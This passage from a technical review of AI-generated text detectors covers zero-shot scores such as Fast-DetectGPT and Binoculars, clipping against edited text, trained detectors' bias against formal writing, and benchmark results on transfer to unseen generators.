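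They also prove that there can be a range of ε in which a clipped detector eventually catches every edited text while the unclipped one, held to a vanishing FPR, catches none in the worst case. In simulations with artificial token sequences, the researchers chose amounts of editing within this range, and the editor always inserted the lowest-scoring tokens. At 4,096 tokens, four clipped detectors caught at least 99.85% of the edited sequences and the unclipped ones caught none.

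In their controlled study on real text, three open-weight models continued Wikipedia passages, news articles and stories for about 220 tokens, and the researchers replaced part of each continuation with human passages. They either scattered the replacements or replaced the ending with human text to which the generator assigned especially low probability. The table shows the average TPR at a target FPR of 5%, before and after clipping. Rank is a token's place in the scoring model's list of candidates, ordered from most to least probable. LRR divides the average surprise, −log p, by the average logarithm of the rank. The entropy gap is the text's average surprise minus its expected value under the model. Binoculars compares the text's surprise under one model with a baseline computed from two models.

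| Detector | No editing | 20% replaced in scattered places | 20% replaced at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank | 70.7% → 65.4% | 0.1% → 21.5% | 0.3% → 34.3% |
| LRR | 71.2% → 67.7% | 22.3% → 48.5% | 30.0% → 51.4% |
| Entropy gap | 91.6% → 87.5% | 61.5% → 84.6% | 71.3% → 82.8% |
| Binoculars | 92.0% → 92.5% | 58.8% → 85.7% | 65.3% → 81.0% |

Clipping lowered the TPR on unedited text for five of the seven detectors, but raised it for all seven at 20% replacement. The Binoculars result is the most relevant to an unknown generator, because Binoculars always used the same two Falcon models, while the other detectors used the generator's own probabilities. The gains may be smaller against an unfamiliar kind of editing, since Li and colleagues chose the floors using texts with the same two kinds of replacement.

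Li and colleagues found smaller gains from clipping for the best detectors on RAID, a collection of human and machine texts with eleven kinds of alteration, including misspellings and swapped words. All detectors except Binoculars used probabilities from a single Falcon model, whichever model had written the text. Clipping raised the TPR of Binoculars by less than one percentage point at every reported level of editing. Rank gained 16 to 26 points but still caught fewer texts than unclipped Binoculars. On paraphrased texts, clipping raised LRR from 38.8% to 48.1% and left Binoculars at 80.8%. Li and colleagues fitted a separate clipping level for each amount or type of alteration, so a user would need to know how a text had been altered to get these gains.

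### When both a person and a model wrote the text

In the controlled study, the researchers replaced up to 50% of the text and still counted a half-human text as machine-written. If a detector called that text human, they recorded a miss. A teacher who wants to know whether the student wrote most of the words might not call it an error.

Schnell describes several ways of working that fall between the two labels. One writer drafts an essay alone and asks a chatbot to correct the grammar. Another accepts a generated outline and writes every sentence. A third supplies the argument and rebuilds each paragraph of a generated draft. "AI-generated" could mean that any machine-produced words remain, or that a model produced most of the words, the first draft, or the main argument. The same document can get different labels under these definitions, so a detector's FPR and TPR have no meaning until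 someone has chosen one.

Commercial detectors now offer a "mixed" label, and the results change considerably depending on whether users count it as AI. Isley and colleagues report the rates for the admissions essays both ways, using GPTZero and a second detector, Pangram. GPTZero's "AI" category includes human text that a model has rewritten.

| What counts as a flag | Share of essays flagged, 2020–2022 | Share of essays flagged, 2025 |
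|---|---|---|
| GPTZero "AI", high confidence | 0.1–0.3% | 29.4% |
| GPTZero "AI" or "mixed", any confidence | 1.0–1.6% | 53.7% |
| Pangram "AI" | 0.0–0.1% | 23.2% |
| Pangram "AI" or "mixed" | 1.4–2.8% | 34.5% |

The differences grow when the user judges applicants instead of essays, since each applicant has five chances of being flagged. Pangram flagged 0.5% of the 2022 applicants when only "AI" labels counted, and 11.9% when "mixed" labels counted too. The definition also affects the direction of the trend. Between 2024 and 2025, the share of essays that Pangram labelled "AI" rose from 17.8% to 23.2%, but the share labelled "AI" or "mixed" fell from 40.7% to 34.5%.

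From 2023 the programme prohibited any use of generative AI, so the broad definition matches its rule, but it also flags many more innocent applicants. Isley and colleagues used the narrow definition for their main results and note that it misses applicants who used AI for part of an essay.

*Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026), by contrast, tests a commercial product with three labels and counts anything other than "fully human-written" as a flag. A "mixed" label is therefore a true positive if a model rewrote the abstract and a false positive if a person wrote all of it. Counting only the strongest label would lower both the product's false positive rate and its true positive rate.

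A test can also assume that a model wrote the whole article and look for a few sentences by somebody else, as Kashtan and Kipnis (2024) do in *An Information-Theoretic Approach for Detecting Edits in AI-Generated Text*. They compute each sentence's perplexity with GPT-2 and compare it with the perplexities of model-written sentences of the same length. This gives a P-value, the probability that a sentence by the model would be at least as surprising. In an article of 100 sentences, about one P-value would fall below 0.01 by chance, so five would suggest edits. Their method combines the P-values using Higher Criticism, a statistic sensitive to a small number of strong deviations, and also lists the suspect sentences. They exclude sentences of about ten tokens or fewer because perplexity doesn't work for them.

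Kashtan and Kipnis's test gives a false positive when it calls an untouched machine article edited. It should give a fully human article the same verdict as an edited one. The test uses surprising passages as evidence of editing, whereas clipping reduces their influence. If a person rewrites five sentences of a ChatGPT article, a detector built to Li and colleagues' definition should flag it as machine-written, and Kashtan and Kipnis's test should reject the claim that a model wrote all of it.

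## What detectors measure in text from models they have not seen

Detectors cannot compute the likelihood ratio when the generator is unknown, so they use substitutes. Zero-shot detectors use the probabilities from a scoring model, usually an open-weight model with a few billion parameters. Trained detectors use what a neural network has learned from the output of other generators.

### Three zero-shot scores

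The simplest score is the text's log-perplexity under the scoring model. Language models mostly choose tokens that other language models also assign high probabilities, and people do so less consistently. A low log-perplexity therefore suggests that a machine wrote the text.

Perplexity can mislead because the detector does not have the prompt. Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024), in *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars*, call this the capybara problem. They asked GPT-4 for a few sentences about a capybara that is an astrophysicist. The request makes "capybara" and "black holes" likely in the reply, but the scoring model sees only the reply. Falcon gave it a log-perplexity of 2.20 nats per token, well above the average for both human and machine text. Human text can also look machine-generated. Any writer would continue "1, 2, 3," with "4, 5, 6", so low perplexity there is not evidence that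 a machine wrote it.

Bao, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Fast-DetectGPT*, correct for this by comparing each token's probability with what one would expect at that position. The scoring model already gives a probability to every possible next token, so a program can calculate the mean and variance of the log probability of a token drawn from that list. Summed over all positions, these give

score = (log probability of the text − expected log probability) / standard deviation

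In the earlier example, a model gives "large" a probability of 0.5 and "big" and "huge" 0.25 each. The expected log probability per word is −1.04, with a standard deviation of 0.35. Over 100 such positions, text that always uses "large" has a total log probability of −69, compared with an expected −104. The standard deviation of the total is 3.5, so the score is 10. Text that uses only "big" and "huge" scores −10. Dividing by the standard deviation makes texts of different lengths comparable, because chance variation in the total grows with the square root of the length.

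DetectGPT, the predecessor of Fast-DetectGPT, needs about a hundred altered versions of each passage. Fast-DetectGPT keeps the passage fixed and considers alternatives one token at a time, so it runs the model only once per passage. On the same texts, DetectGPT took about 22 hours and Fast-DetectGPT took about four minutes.

When one model supplies both the probabilities and the alternatives, the score's numerator is the text's log probability plus the model's entropy summed over the text. Bao and colleagues tested these two parts separately on text from five open-weight models, using each generator as its own scoring model. The average AUROC was 0.87 for log probability alone, 0.50 for entropy alone, and 0.99 for the combined and normalised score. Entropy alone did no better than chance here, but it measures how much surprise to expect from the context.

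Binoculars, the detector built by Hans and colleagues, divides where Fast-DetectGPT subtracts:

score = log-perplexity / cross-perplexity

The numerator is the text's log-perplexity under Falcon-7B-Instruct, a model trained to follow instructions. The denominator is the average surprise under the same model if the base model, Falcon-7B, chose each next token. Human texts average about 1, and the detector flags anything below 0.901. The capybara text scored 0.73, which implies a denominator of about 3.0 nats per token. GPT-4's reply was unusual under Falcon-7B-Instruct, but less so than Falcon-7B's own choices would have been.

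Neither correction recovers evidence that log probabilities do not contain. In *AdaDetectGPT*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2025) imagine a kingdom whose people say only "yes" and "no", and impostors who say "yes" with a fixed probability close to one half. Both words then have almost the same log probability under the impostors' distribution, so every text gets almost the same score, even if real citizens say "yes" 90% of the time. Counting the yeses would expose the impostors. AdaDetectGPT therefore learns a transformation of the log probabilities from training texts. If impostors say "yes" 51% of the time, a function that turns log 0.51 into 1 and log 0.49 into 0 makes the score a count of yeses.

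Zhou and colleagues also show that when the same model wrote the text, supplies the alternatives and does the scoring, the scores of long texts approach a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Flagging everything above −1.64 then misses about 5% of that model's texts. Bao and colleagues, by contrast, report typical scores of about 3 for machine text and 0 for human text. Typical scores depend on which models do the scoring and which one wrote the text, so a threshold that suits one combination may be useless for another.

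### When the scoring model is not the generator

For a text x from generator M and a scoring model S, −log S(x) = −log M(x) + log(M(x)/S(x)). Averaging both sides over the generator's texts gives

average log-perplexity = entropy of the generator + KL divergence of the generator from the scoring model

with both terms measured per token. The same identity holds for human text, with the human distribution in place of M. The KL divergence here averages over the generator's text, whereas the one in the discussion of text length averaged over human text.

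In the following invented example, a detector flags texts with a log-perplexity below 2.65 nats per token.

| Source | Entropy | KL divergence from the scoring model | Average log-perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 2.7 | 0.3 | 3.0 |
| Familiar generator | 2.0 | 0.3 | 2.3 |
| Unfamiliar generator | 2.4 | 0.6 | 3.0 |
| Remote generator | 2.4 | 0.9 | 3.3 |

Suppose that the surprise of a single token has a standard deviation of 3 nats and that tokens are independent. The average over 500 tokens then has a standard deviation of 0.13 nats, and the detector flags about 0.5% of human texts and 99.5% of the familiar generator's. It flags only about 0.5% of the unfamiliar generator's texts, although that generator's entropy is lower than people's, because its word choices differ from the scoring model's by just enough to raise the average surprise to the human level.

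Longer texts usually help a detector, but they don't help with these two generators. The unfamiliar generator's texts have the same average as human texts at any length. The remote generator's texts have a higher average than human texts, so the detector's AUROC on them falls from 0.24 at 100 tokens to 0.06 at 500. A user with the unfamiliar generator's own probabilities might still separate its texts from human ones easily.

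Subtracting the expected surprise does not remove the problem. Before normalisation, Fast-DetectGPT's average score per token is the scoring model's own entropy along the text minus the sum in the last column. When the next token is hard to predict, both terms rise and the increases largely cancel, but the KL divergence remains.

Chen and Khisti (2026), in *Black-Box Detection of LLM-Generated Text Using Generalized Jensen Shannon Divergence*, measured how much worse detection gets when the detector uses probabilities from a model other than the generator. They had four open-weight models continue news articles and ran Fast-DetectGPT on the text twice, once with the generator's own probabilities and once with those of GPT2-Large, a 2019 model.

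| Generator | AUROC with its own probabilities | AUROC with GPT2-Large |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| OPT-2.7B | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| GPT-Neo-2.7B | 0.99 | 0.82 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.91 | 0.62 |

The loss on text from unseen models ranges from two points to nearly thirty, and the user cannot tell beforehand how large it will be. On text by GPT-5-Chat, log probability and Binoculars each had an AUROC of 0.50 and Fast-DetectGPT had 0.43, averaged over news, stories and Wikipedia-style passages.

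A larger scoring model often helps but does not guarantee better detection. With Qwen-3-32B as the scoring model, Fast-DetectGPT reached an AUROC of 0.85 on GPT-5-Chat's news articles and 0.70 on its stories. Two 14-billion-parameter scoring models gave very different results on the news articles, 0.78 for Qwen-3-14B and 0.49 for a version of Qwen trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1. The second model gave 0.35 on the stories. Reversing the detector's verdicts would raise that to 0.65, but someone without samples from the generator would not know to reverse them.

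Hans and colleagues suggest that zero-shot detectors transfer to unseen models because current models share nearly the same architecture and much of their training text. They expect the KL divergence in the table to stay small for most generators.

### Two attempts to repair the mismatch

*DivScore* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2025) gives a theorem about detectors whose score rises or falls steadily with a text's probability under the scoring model. According to the theorem, these detectors' AUROC increases with the KL divergence of human writing from the generator minus that of the scoring model from the generator.

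The theorem captures part of the problem, but its proof has gaps. It assumes that scores follow normal curves. It starts from averages made up of an entropy and a KL divergence and then drops the entropies without explanation. It also measures the divergences from the generator, whereas the identity requires divergences from the scoring model. The correct gap between human and machine averages is

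gap = (human entropy − generator entropy) + (human KL divergence − generator KL divergence)

For the familiar generator in the table, the two KL divergences are equal, so a rule based on them alone would predict an AUROC of 0.5. However, the scores differ by 0.7 nats because the generator has lower entropy.

In a specialised field, a general scoring model may match all text poorly, including the generator's. When GPT-4o continued Australian legal documents, Binoculars had an AUROC of 0.38. DivScore reached 0.99 on the same documents. It fine-tunes its scoring model, Mistral-7B, on DeepSeek-R1's answers to medical and legal questions and compares the adapted model with the original. Fine-tuning on human-written medical and legal text instead gave a lower AUROC than no fine-tuning. This may be because detection relies on human text being more surprising to the model than machine text, and training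 on human text makes it less surprising.

This approach requires the user to know the field in advance and to have machine-written text from it. The result still shows some transfer from one generator to another, because GPT-4o did not write the answers used for fine-tuning.

Chen and Khisti's detector, SurpMark, keeps the mismatched scoring model and looks for a more stable pattern in its output. The method has four steps:

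1. GPT2-Large calculates the surprise of every token.
2. A clustering algorithm sorts these values into six or seven levels, from "predictable" to "highly surprising".
3. The program counts how often each level follows each other level, which gives a table of transitions.
4. It compares this table with one from a collection of human texts and one from a collection of machine texts, and assigns the text to the closer of the two.

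The order of surprise levels matters because language models tend to follow a surprising token with a predictable one. In GPT-5-Chat's news articles, the overall mix of surprise levels was almost the same as in human articles, but the transitions between levels differed about thirty times as much, as measured by Jensen–Shannon divergence. For GPT-J, an older model, the two differences were about equal. Any score that averages over tokens discards the order, as in the earlier example of a model that strictly alternates between a and b.

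SurpMark's average AUROC on GPT-5-Chat was about 0.8. It detected 31% of the machine-generated news articles at a 1% false positive rate (FPR), compared with 2% for Fast-DetectGPT. The test used only 150 human texts per collection, so a 1% FPR means that one or two of them were wrongly flagged.

The machine reference texts, however, came from the generator under test. Chen and Khisti had it write 300 texts for each collection, so SurpMark can handle a generator whose probabilities are unknown, but not one it has no samples from. Part of its advantage comes from these samples. On GPT-5-Chat's stories, a version that compared only the mix of levels with the references reached an AUROC of 0.78, and adding the transitions raised this to 0.82. The transitions helped more on news, where they raised the AUROC from 0.56 to 0.84. A professor who does not know which chatbot a student used could not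 collect such references, though references from other models might help if most models share the recovery pattern.

### What trained detectors pick up

A trained detector can score a text without an explicit probability for it. Its developers start with a neural network that turns a text into a list of several hundred numbers, called a representation. They add a final layer that converts the list into a score, then adjust the whole network on labelled human and machine texts. *Steer-to-Detect* leaves the network unchanged and learns only a single vector to add to the network's internal activations and an average direction for each class. Its score measures how much closer the text's representation points to the machine direction than to the human one.

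Developers do not choose which properties of the text a detector's scores reflect. In *Amplifying, Not Learning*, Smirnov (2026) investigated what carries over to new generators by testing detectors on text from generators absent from the training data. He mainly studied a detector built on ELECTRA, a 110-million-parameter network, and repeated many of the tests with RoBERTa and DeBERTa.

Smirnov started with the network before fine-tuning. He subtracted the average representation of human texts from that of machine texts, which gives a direction in the space of representations. Fluent, predictable writing lies towards the machine end of this direction, whether a person or a machine wrote it. Smirnov calls this property typicality. He then split the fine-tuned detector into the part that uses this direction, inherited from the original network, and a remainder that fine-tuning added.

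On unseen generators, the inherited part alone had an AUROC of 0.72 to 0.86, depending on the test, compared with only 0.55 to 0.60 for the remainder and 0.84 for the full detector. The remainder helped mainly with generators in the training data, and it also contained some information about which model had written a text. Smirnov concludes that fine-tuning mostly amplifies an existing signal.

Another test used a probe, a simple linear classifier trained on the representations of the unchanged network. With the same training data, the probe scored 0.752 on text from unseen generators and the fine-tuned detector scored 0.831. The probe's margin above chance was 76% of the detector's.

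Smirnov also reports that a probe with about 25 labelled texts per class reached 0.893, against 0.831 for the detector fine-tuned on about 30,000 texts. An appendix describes the probe's examples as "target labels", which suggests that they came from the collections under test. If so, the probe had samples of the new generators' text and the fine-tuned detector did not. The result is good evidence that a few samples from a new generator help a lot in detecting its text, but it does not show that a small probe beats a fine-tuned detector on a generator nobody has sampled.

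If typicality is what transfers, removing differences in typicality should reduce detection most on new generators. When Smirnov selected human and machine texts with matching positions along the typicality direction, AUROC on unseen generators fell from 0.85 to 0.58, while it stayed at 0.99 on generators from the training distribution. The detector had therefore learned other differences, but they helped little on unseen generators.

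Matching the texts on perplexity under an outside language model barely changed the result, which was 0.83, so the direction is not simply perplexity as a zero-shot detector would measure it. "Typicality" is Smirnov's interpretation of a pattern inside the network. Because he defined the pattern from the difference between machine and human texts, matching on it should cause some loss. The fall to 0.58 did not recur in his experiments on Chinese text and Python code, where several other cues separated the new generator from people. The split did recur there, with the inherited part transferring better than the remainder.

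Experiments that change the text support this interpretation. Raising a generator's temperature, which makes its choices less predictable, led the detector to accept 86 of 100 previously flagged texts as human. Correcting the grammar of essays by non-native speakers raised the detector's score by 0.15 to 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1, about three times as much as it did for writing that was already fluent.

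### Why formal writers get flagged

At equal length, 74% to 98% of the text from 2025 commercial models was more predictable than the median text by a professional human writer, depending on the model and the writers. Because people can also write predictably, a detector that relies on predictability will tend to rank polished human prose close to machine text.

The false positive rate depends on how much new machine text the user wants to catch. With a threshold that catches 90% of the text from familiar generators, Smirnov's ELECTRA detector flagged 5.5% of formal essays by native-speaking students. Catching 90% of the text from unseen generators required a much lower threshold. The detector then flagged 69% of formal human writing when that writing came from a different kind of source than the machine text. When both came from the same domain, the false positive rate was 13%.

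Smirnov also compared 56 publicly available detectors. Those that best distinguished human text from the output of unseen generators tended to flag formal human writing most often. The rank correlation between cross-generator AUROC and fairness to formal writers was −0.85. No detector had both an AUROC above 0.85 and a fairness score above 0.5.

The trade-off is probably real, but it looks stronger than it is because Smirnov excluded 20 detectors that did badly on both measures. If two unrelated quantities were spread evenly between 0 and 1, dropping every case below 0.5 on both would produce a correlation of about −0.36. Whether the region is empty also depends on where he drew its edges. A detector from the company Fakespot had an AUROC of 0.995 and a fairness score of 0.4955, so a cut-off of 0.49 would have put it inside.

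He then tried to remove the bias. Erasing the typicality direction from the representations kept the transfer to new generators but increased the share of formal essays flagged by about 11 percentage points. Training the detector to ignore the direction reduced its AUROC on new generators from 0.76 to 0.16 in one case. Adding labelled formal essays to the training data cut the share flagged from 68% to 42%, but in some versions the false positives moved to other groups of writers, such as non-native speakers.

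Among the zero-shot scores, log-perplexity ranked formal human writing as more machine-like than informal human writing, but Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars did not. Smirnov attributes the difference to the human term of the likelihood ratio, which log-perplexity leaves out and correcting for expected surprise partly restores. But in his data, Binoculars caught 16% of the text from held-out generators, while the trained detector caught 97% at the same FPR.

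Smirnov calls his result a "no-go", and the propositions he proves concern detectors whose verdict on human text depends on a single number, the text's position along the typicality direction. For such a detector, the TPR cannot exceed the FPR among formal writers by more than the total variation distance (TV) between the two groups' positions. This is the earlier inequality applied to one feature of the text instead of the whole text. His measurements support the single-number assumption for familiar generators, but detection on unseen ones used three to ten directions.

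He writes in an appendix that the broader statement, that any method which stops relying on typicality must lose its ability to generalise, "is not a theorem", because proving it would require assuming the conclusion. It is a pattern he found across three small networks, several larger language models fine-tuned as detectors, and six families of corrections. A detector built on Llama-3-8B weakens the pattern. It flagged 61% of *New York Times* articles at its default threshold, but raising the threshold cut this to 16% while the detector still caught 90% of the machine text. His experiments do not rule out that a detector might generalise without penalising formal prose by using another habit that language models share, such as the recovery after a surprising token.

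### Human text that the scoring model already knows

A text can be predictable because of its style or because it appears repeatedly in the training data, as with the nursery rhyme mentioned earlier. Hans and colleagues ran Binoculars on eleven famous texts, and three fell on the machine side of the threshold. The United States Constitution scored 0.76, about the same as the capybara story.

Koike, Dugan and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Text Detectors are Membership Inference Attacks*, prove that the best test for whether a model wrote a text and the best test for whether its developers trained it on that text use the same ratio, M(x)/H(x), which is the probability that the model produces the text divided by the probability that a person writes it. The proof assumes a model with unlimited capacity that reproduces the frequencies in its training data exactly. If people would write a passage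 once in a million texts and it makes up three in a million of the training texts, the ratio is 3, although a person wrote every copy. Real models do not meet this assumption, but when Koike and colleagues ranked detectors and training-data tests on both tasks, the two rankings had a correlation of about 0.7. Binoculars came first on both.

The effect on ordinary published prose seems to be smaller. Chen and Khisti scored human answers published in 2023 with GPT2-Large, which is too old to have trained on them, and with a Qwen model from 2024. The average jump in surprise from one token to the next was 2.86 nats under GPT2-Large and 2.80 under Qwen, compared with 2.06 for machine text under Qwen. Training exposure may account for some of that small shift towards the machine value, although the two models differ in other ways. A recent scoring model can be closer to current generators than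 an old one, but it has also trained on more of the published human writing that a detector should not flag.

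## Experiments on unseen generators

In theory, a detector trained on one model's text may catch nearly all of another model's text or almost none of it. Experiments on text from models outside the training data can show where detectors fall between these extremes, but many published experiments use easier tests.

### What a fair test needs

To find out whether the detector it bought last year will catch essays from a chatbot released this year, a university should test a detector whose developers had no text from that chatbot. The human and machine essays should cover the same topics at similar lengths, because otherwise the detector can do well by recognising topic or length. The testers should fix the threshold before they score any of the test essays. They can set it using only other human writing, since the false positive rate depends only on the scores of human text.

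Finally, they should report the TPR at a low FPR, with enough human essays to measure that rate. An FPR of 0.1% is one essay in a thousand, so 200 human essays are far too few. David's (2026) University of Waterloo master's thesis, *On the Generalizability of AI-Generated Text Detection*, used pools of millions of human documents for this purpose.

Baidya, Baidya and Chawla (2026), in *Detecting the Machine*, compared people's answers to questions with ChatGPT's. Chatbots usually write longer answers than people do, so the researchers matched each human answer with a machine answer within 20% of its word count. Xia, Stańczak and Roth (2026), in *Explaining Generalization of AI-Generated Text Detectors Through Linguistic Analysis*, also deleted section titles, bullet points and openings such as "Certainly!" from the machine texts. These deletions make the test harder than some real cases,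 since a careless student may leave such features in.

Researchers break the rule about thresholds more often. In *C-HAT-Bench*, Yang, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained two detectors of Chinese text on one subject area, one generator or one kind of human–AI collaboration at a time, and tested them on the others. For each combination, they chose the threshold with the largest gap between TPR and FPR on the labelled test texts and reported the accuracy at that threshold. A detector trained on news averaged 87% accuracy in the four other subject areas. But a user facing an unknown generator has no labelled examples of its text and so could not have found those thresholds. The paper's main comparison of 17 ready-made detectors avoids the problem by using AUROC, which does not depend on a threshold.

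Choosing a detector's threshold after testing can hide how poorly it performs at its default threshold, as results from Baidya and colleagues show. They trained a RoBERTa detector on ChatGPT's answers and tested it on answers that Mistral-7B, an open-weight model, gave to questions from the Reddit forum Explain Like I'm Five. The AUROC was 0.974, meaning the detector ranked most machine answers above most human ones, but its accuracy at the default threshold of 0.5 was only 80%. Almost all of its errors were false positives, because it gave nearly every machine answer a score close to 1. It flagged about 40% of the human answers, compared with about 6% in the ChatGPT data. If the scores had followed normal distributions, a threshold chosen after testing would have raised the accuracy to about 92%.

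### How the favourites of older benchmarks have fared

Much of the newer work builds on two benchmarks from 2023 and 2024, MAGE and RAID. MAGE compared detectors across many subject areas and generators, and RAID added unseen models, different sampling settings and deliberately altered text. According to David's review, many detectors that did well in ideal conditions lost a lot of accuracy on RAID's altered texts. RoBERTa-based classifiers were the most robust, as was Binoculars among zero-shot detectors.

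David then tried both kinds of detector on newer models. Binoculars uses no training examples, so every model was new to it. The RoBERTa detectors were trained on text from the same model they had to detect.

| Machine text | Binoculars, AUROC | Binoculars, TPR at 1% FPR | RoBERTa, TPR at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, academic | 0.99 | 62% | 99% |
| GPT-4o, academic | 0.88 | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-4o, news | 0.97 | 1% | 100% |
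| o4-mini, news | 0.95 | 11% | 100% |
| o4-mini, stories | 0.97 | 30% | 97% |

On GPT-4o's news articles, Binoculars had an AUROC of 0.97, but at a 1% FPR it caught no more machine text than random flagging would. It caught 62% to 94% of the stories by Anthropic's models. On academic text, its TPR fell from 49% for Claude 3 Opus to 6% for Claude 4 Sonnet.

David suggests that newer models write text that is statistically closer to human writing. This may be true of the statistic that Binoculars uses, but not of the texts as a whole. A TPR of 100% at a 1% FPR implies a total variation distance (TV) of about 0.99, so GPT-4o's academic texts were still very different from the human ones. The RoBERTa detectors used differences that Binoculars missed, but they had the advantage of samples from the right model.

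### The same kinds of text from a new model

To measure transfer, David trained a RoBERTa detector on text from one OpenAI model at a time and tested it on text from the other three. All four models wrote academic texts, news and stories from the same kinds of prompt, in passages of at most 256 tokens, so only the model changed between training and testing. The table shows the TPR at a 1% FPR, averaged over ten training runs.

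| Trained on | Tested on GPT-3.5 | Tested on GPT-4o | Tested on GPT-4.1 | Tested on o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 (March 2023) | 97% | 92% | 57% | 22% |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 89% | 98% | 81% | 53% |
| GPT-4.1 (April 2025) | 65% | 80% | 96% | 75% |
| o4-mini (April 2025) | 56% | 76% | 96% | 98% |

A detector trained on GPT-4o caught 81% of the texts from one OpenAI model released eleven months later and 53% of those from another. Among OpenAI's models, detection rates generally fell more on newer models than on older ones. The pattern was reversed for Anthropic's models. The detector trained on Claude 3 Opus caught 58% of Claude 4 Sonnet's texts, while the one trained on Claude 4 Sonnet caught 48% of Claude 3 Opus's.

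Age is only part of the explanation. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 and o4-mini in the same month, yet the detector trained on o4-mini caught 96% of GPT-4.1's texts, while the detector trained on GPT-4.1 caught 75% of o4-mini's. The amount of training data does not explain the difference between old and new models. David had about 4,000 labelled examples per subject area for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o and only 800 for o4-mini, but the o4-mini detector did better on GPT-3.5's texts than the GPT-3.5 detector did on o4-mini's.

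The thesis does not test transfer from one company's models to another's, or unseen models at a 0.1% FPR. At that rate, David evaluated only detectors trained on every model in the test, and even these were unstable. One detector, trained on all eight models, caught 8%, 16% and 90% of GPT-4o's texts in three training runs that differed only in their random starting point. David attributes the instability partly to the small number of human texts with scores near such a high threshold. The same detector could catch 90% of each model's texts at an average FPR of 0.5% to 0.6%, but David found the thresholds for this by searching afterwards.

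Baidya and colleagues tested transfer between companies at a less demanding level, applying five detectors trained on ChatGPT's answers to answers by five open-weight models, from TinyLlama to Llama 2 (13B). When the questions came from the same collection as in training, RoBERTa's AUROC was between 0.976 and 0.993 on the five new models, compared with 0.999 on ChatGPT. Catching 95% of the answers by Llama 3.1 (8B) with RoBERTa required an FPR of 3%. Other detectors transferred less well. BERT, for example, had an AUROC of 0.917 on the smallest Qwen model, and catching 95% of that model's answers required an FPR of 34%.

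Baidya and colleagues compared each model's answers with ChatGPT's in DeBERTa's internal representations and found no sign that detectors trained on ChatGPT lose more on models that are farther from it. They found a weak tendency in the opposite direction. The two Qwen models were among the closest to ChatGPT and caused the largest losses. Only one of six correlations was statistically significant, so this tendency may be due to chance. The result fits the theory, since a new model can be close to the old one and still lack the particular habit that a detector relies on.

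The best generator to train on also depends on the detector. In the Chinese experiments by Yang and colleagues, training on GPT's text worked best for one detector and worst for the other.

A lower AUROC on a new model does not always mean that transfer failed, because some models are easier to detect than others. *Beyond Raw Detection Scores* (Wu, Cheung and colleagues, 2026) reports results for plain log-likelihood as if it had been trained on text by GPT4All. Training could only set a threshold for this method, which does not affect the AUROC. On essays, its AUROC was 0.96 for GPT4All, 0.99 for ChatGLM and 0.91 for Dolly, so the differences must come from the generators. ChatGLM, an "unseen" model, was easier to detect than GPT4All, the "seen" one.

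### A new prompt or a new kind of text

Xia and colleagues designed their experiment to separate these effects. Seven models wrote scientific abstracts, news, product reviews and answers to questions in response to six kinds of prompt. For each of the 168 combinations of model, prompt and kind of text, the researchers trained one detector based on RoBERTa and another based on DeBERTa. They then changed one of the three factors at a time and kept the other two fixed.

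Detectors were nearly perfect when the test text was of the same kind, and from the same model, as the training text. Accuracy fell most when the kind of text changed. Detectors trained on abstracts were right as little as 57% of the time on news, where guessing would give 50%. Changing the model mattered mainly for detectors trained on text from Qwen or Solar models and tested on text from Llama.

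Most prompt changes had little effect on accuracy. The exception was prompts that included three human texts from the same collection as examples. Accuracy fell to between 80% and 89% when a detector was trained on the output of these prompts and tested on text from the other prompts, or the reverse. A prompt that asked for the style of a single human text reduced accuracy much less.

Accuracy does not show how many of the errors were false positives, and it can make a large drop in detection look small. David's worst result, a TPR of 22% at a 1% FPR, corresponds to an accuracy of about 60% on a balanced test. A large enough change of model can therefore reduce detection about as much as the worst change in the kind of text.

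The researchers also tested whether properties of the text could predict these losses. They compared changes in 80 linguistic features, such as verb tense and pronoun use, with the changes in accuracy. When the model changed, the strongest correlation was 0.42, for the share of past-tense verbs. When the kind of text changed, no feature had a significant correlation after they corrected for the number of features tested. A user cannot yet predict from a new kind of writing how much accuracy a detector will lose.

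Yang and colleagues isolated the effect of the prompt in another way. They asked the same six models to write a counterpart to each of 5,000 human-written Chinese texts. The first prompt described only the task. The second added the key content of the human text, and the third also added the conventions of the subject area. The table gives the AUROC of four ready-made detectors.

| Detector | Task only | Key content added | Conventions added |
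|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ-3B (trained) | 0.998 | 0.786 | 0.771 |
| SpecDetect (zero-shot) | 0.906 | 0.882 | 0.842 |
| Binoculars (zero-shot) | 0.867 | 0.794 | 0.752 |
| Fast-DetectGPT (zero-shot) | 0.727 | 0.608 | 0.600 |

The detailed prompts supplied content that a person had chosen, which may be why the resulting texts look more human. Adding one human text as a further example changed the AUROC by less than 0.01 for all 17 detectors. The trained detector's performance dropped the most, although it was nearly perfect on the simplest prompt, so testing it only on that prompt would have greatly overestimated its performance.

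Baidya and colleagues conclude that a new domain hurts detectors more than a new model does. In their most striking case, DeBERTa, trained on ChatGPT's answers, had an AUROC of only 0.499 to 0.607 on five new models' answers to questions from a separate Explain Like I'm Five collection. It still recognised machine answers, but it also rated human answers as likely machine-written, with an average score of 0.85 out of 1. Because it failed by misjudging human answers, a new generator cannot be the main cause.

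"New domain" is probably not the right description, though. About 69% of the question-and-answer pairs in the ChatGPT collection came from the same Reddit forum, so the difference may lie in how the answers in each collection were selected and cleaned rather than in their subjects. The exact figures also deserve little weight. The same detector had an AUROC of 0.876 on Mistral-7B's answers to questions from this second collection, even though its average scores were 0.85 for human answers and more than 0.999 for machine ones. When most scores of both kinds are close to 1, the AUROC depends on tiny differences between them. Other detectors did better, and ELECTRA had an AUROC of at least 0.91 on all five models.

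Wu and colleagues' results also suggest that the dataset can matter more than the model. Plain log-likelihood detected ChatGPT's text with an AUROC of 0.99 in a collection of essays but 0.67 in DetectRL, a benchmark that includes academic writing, news, stories and reviews.

### Models that came out after the training data

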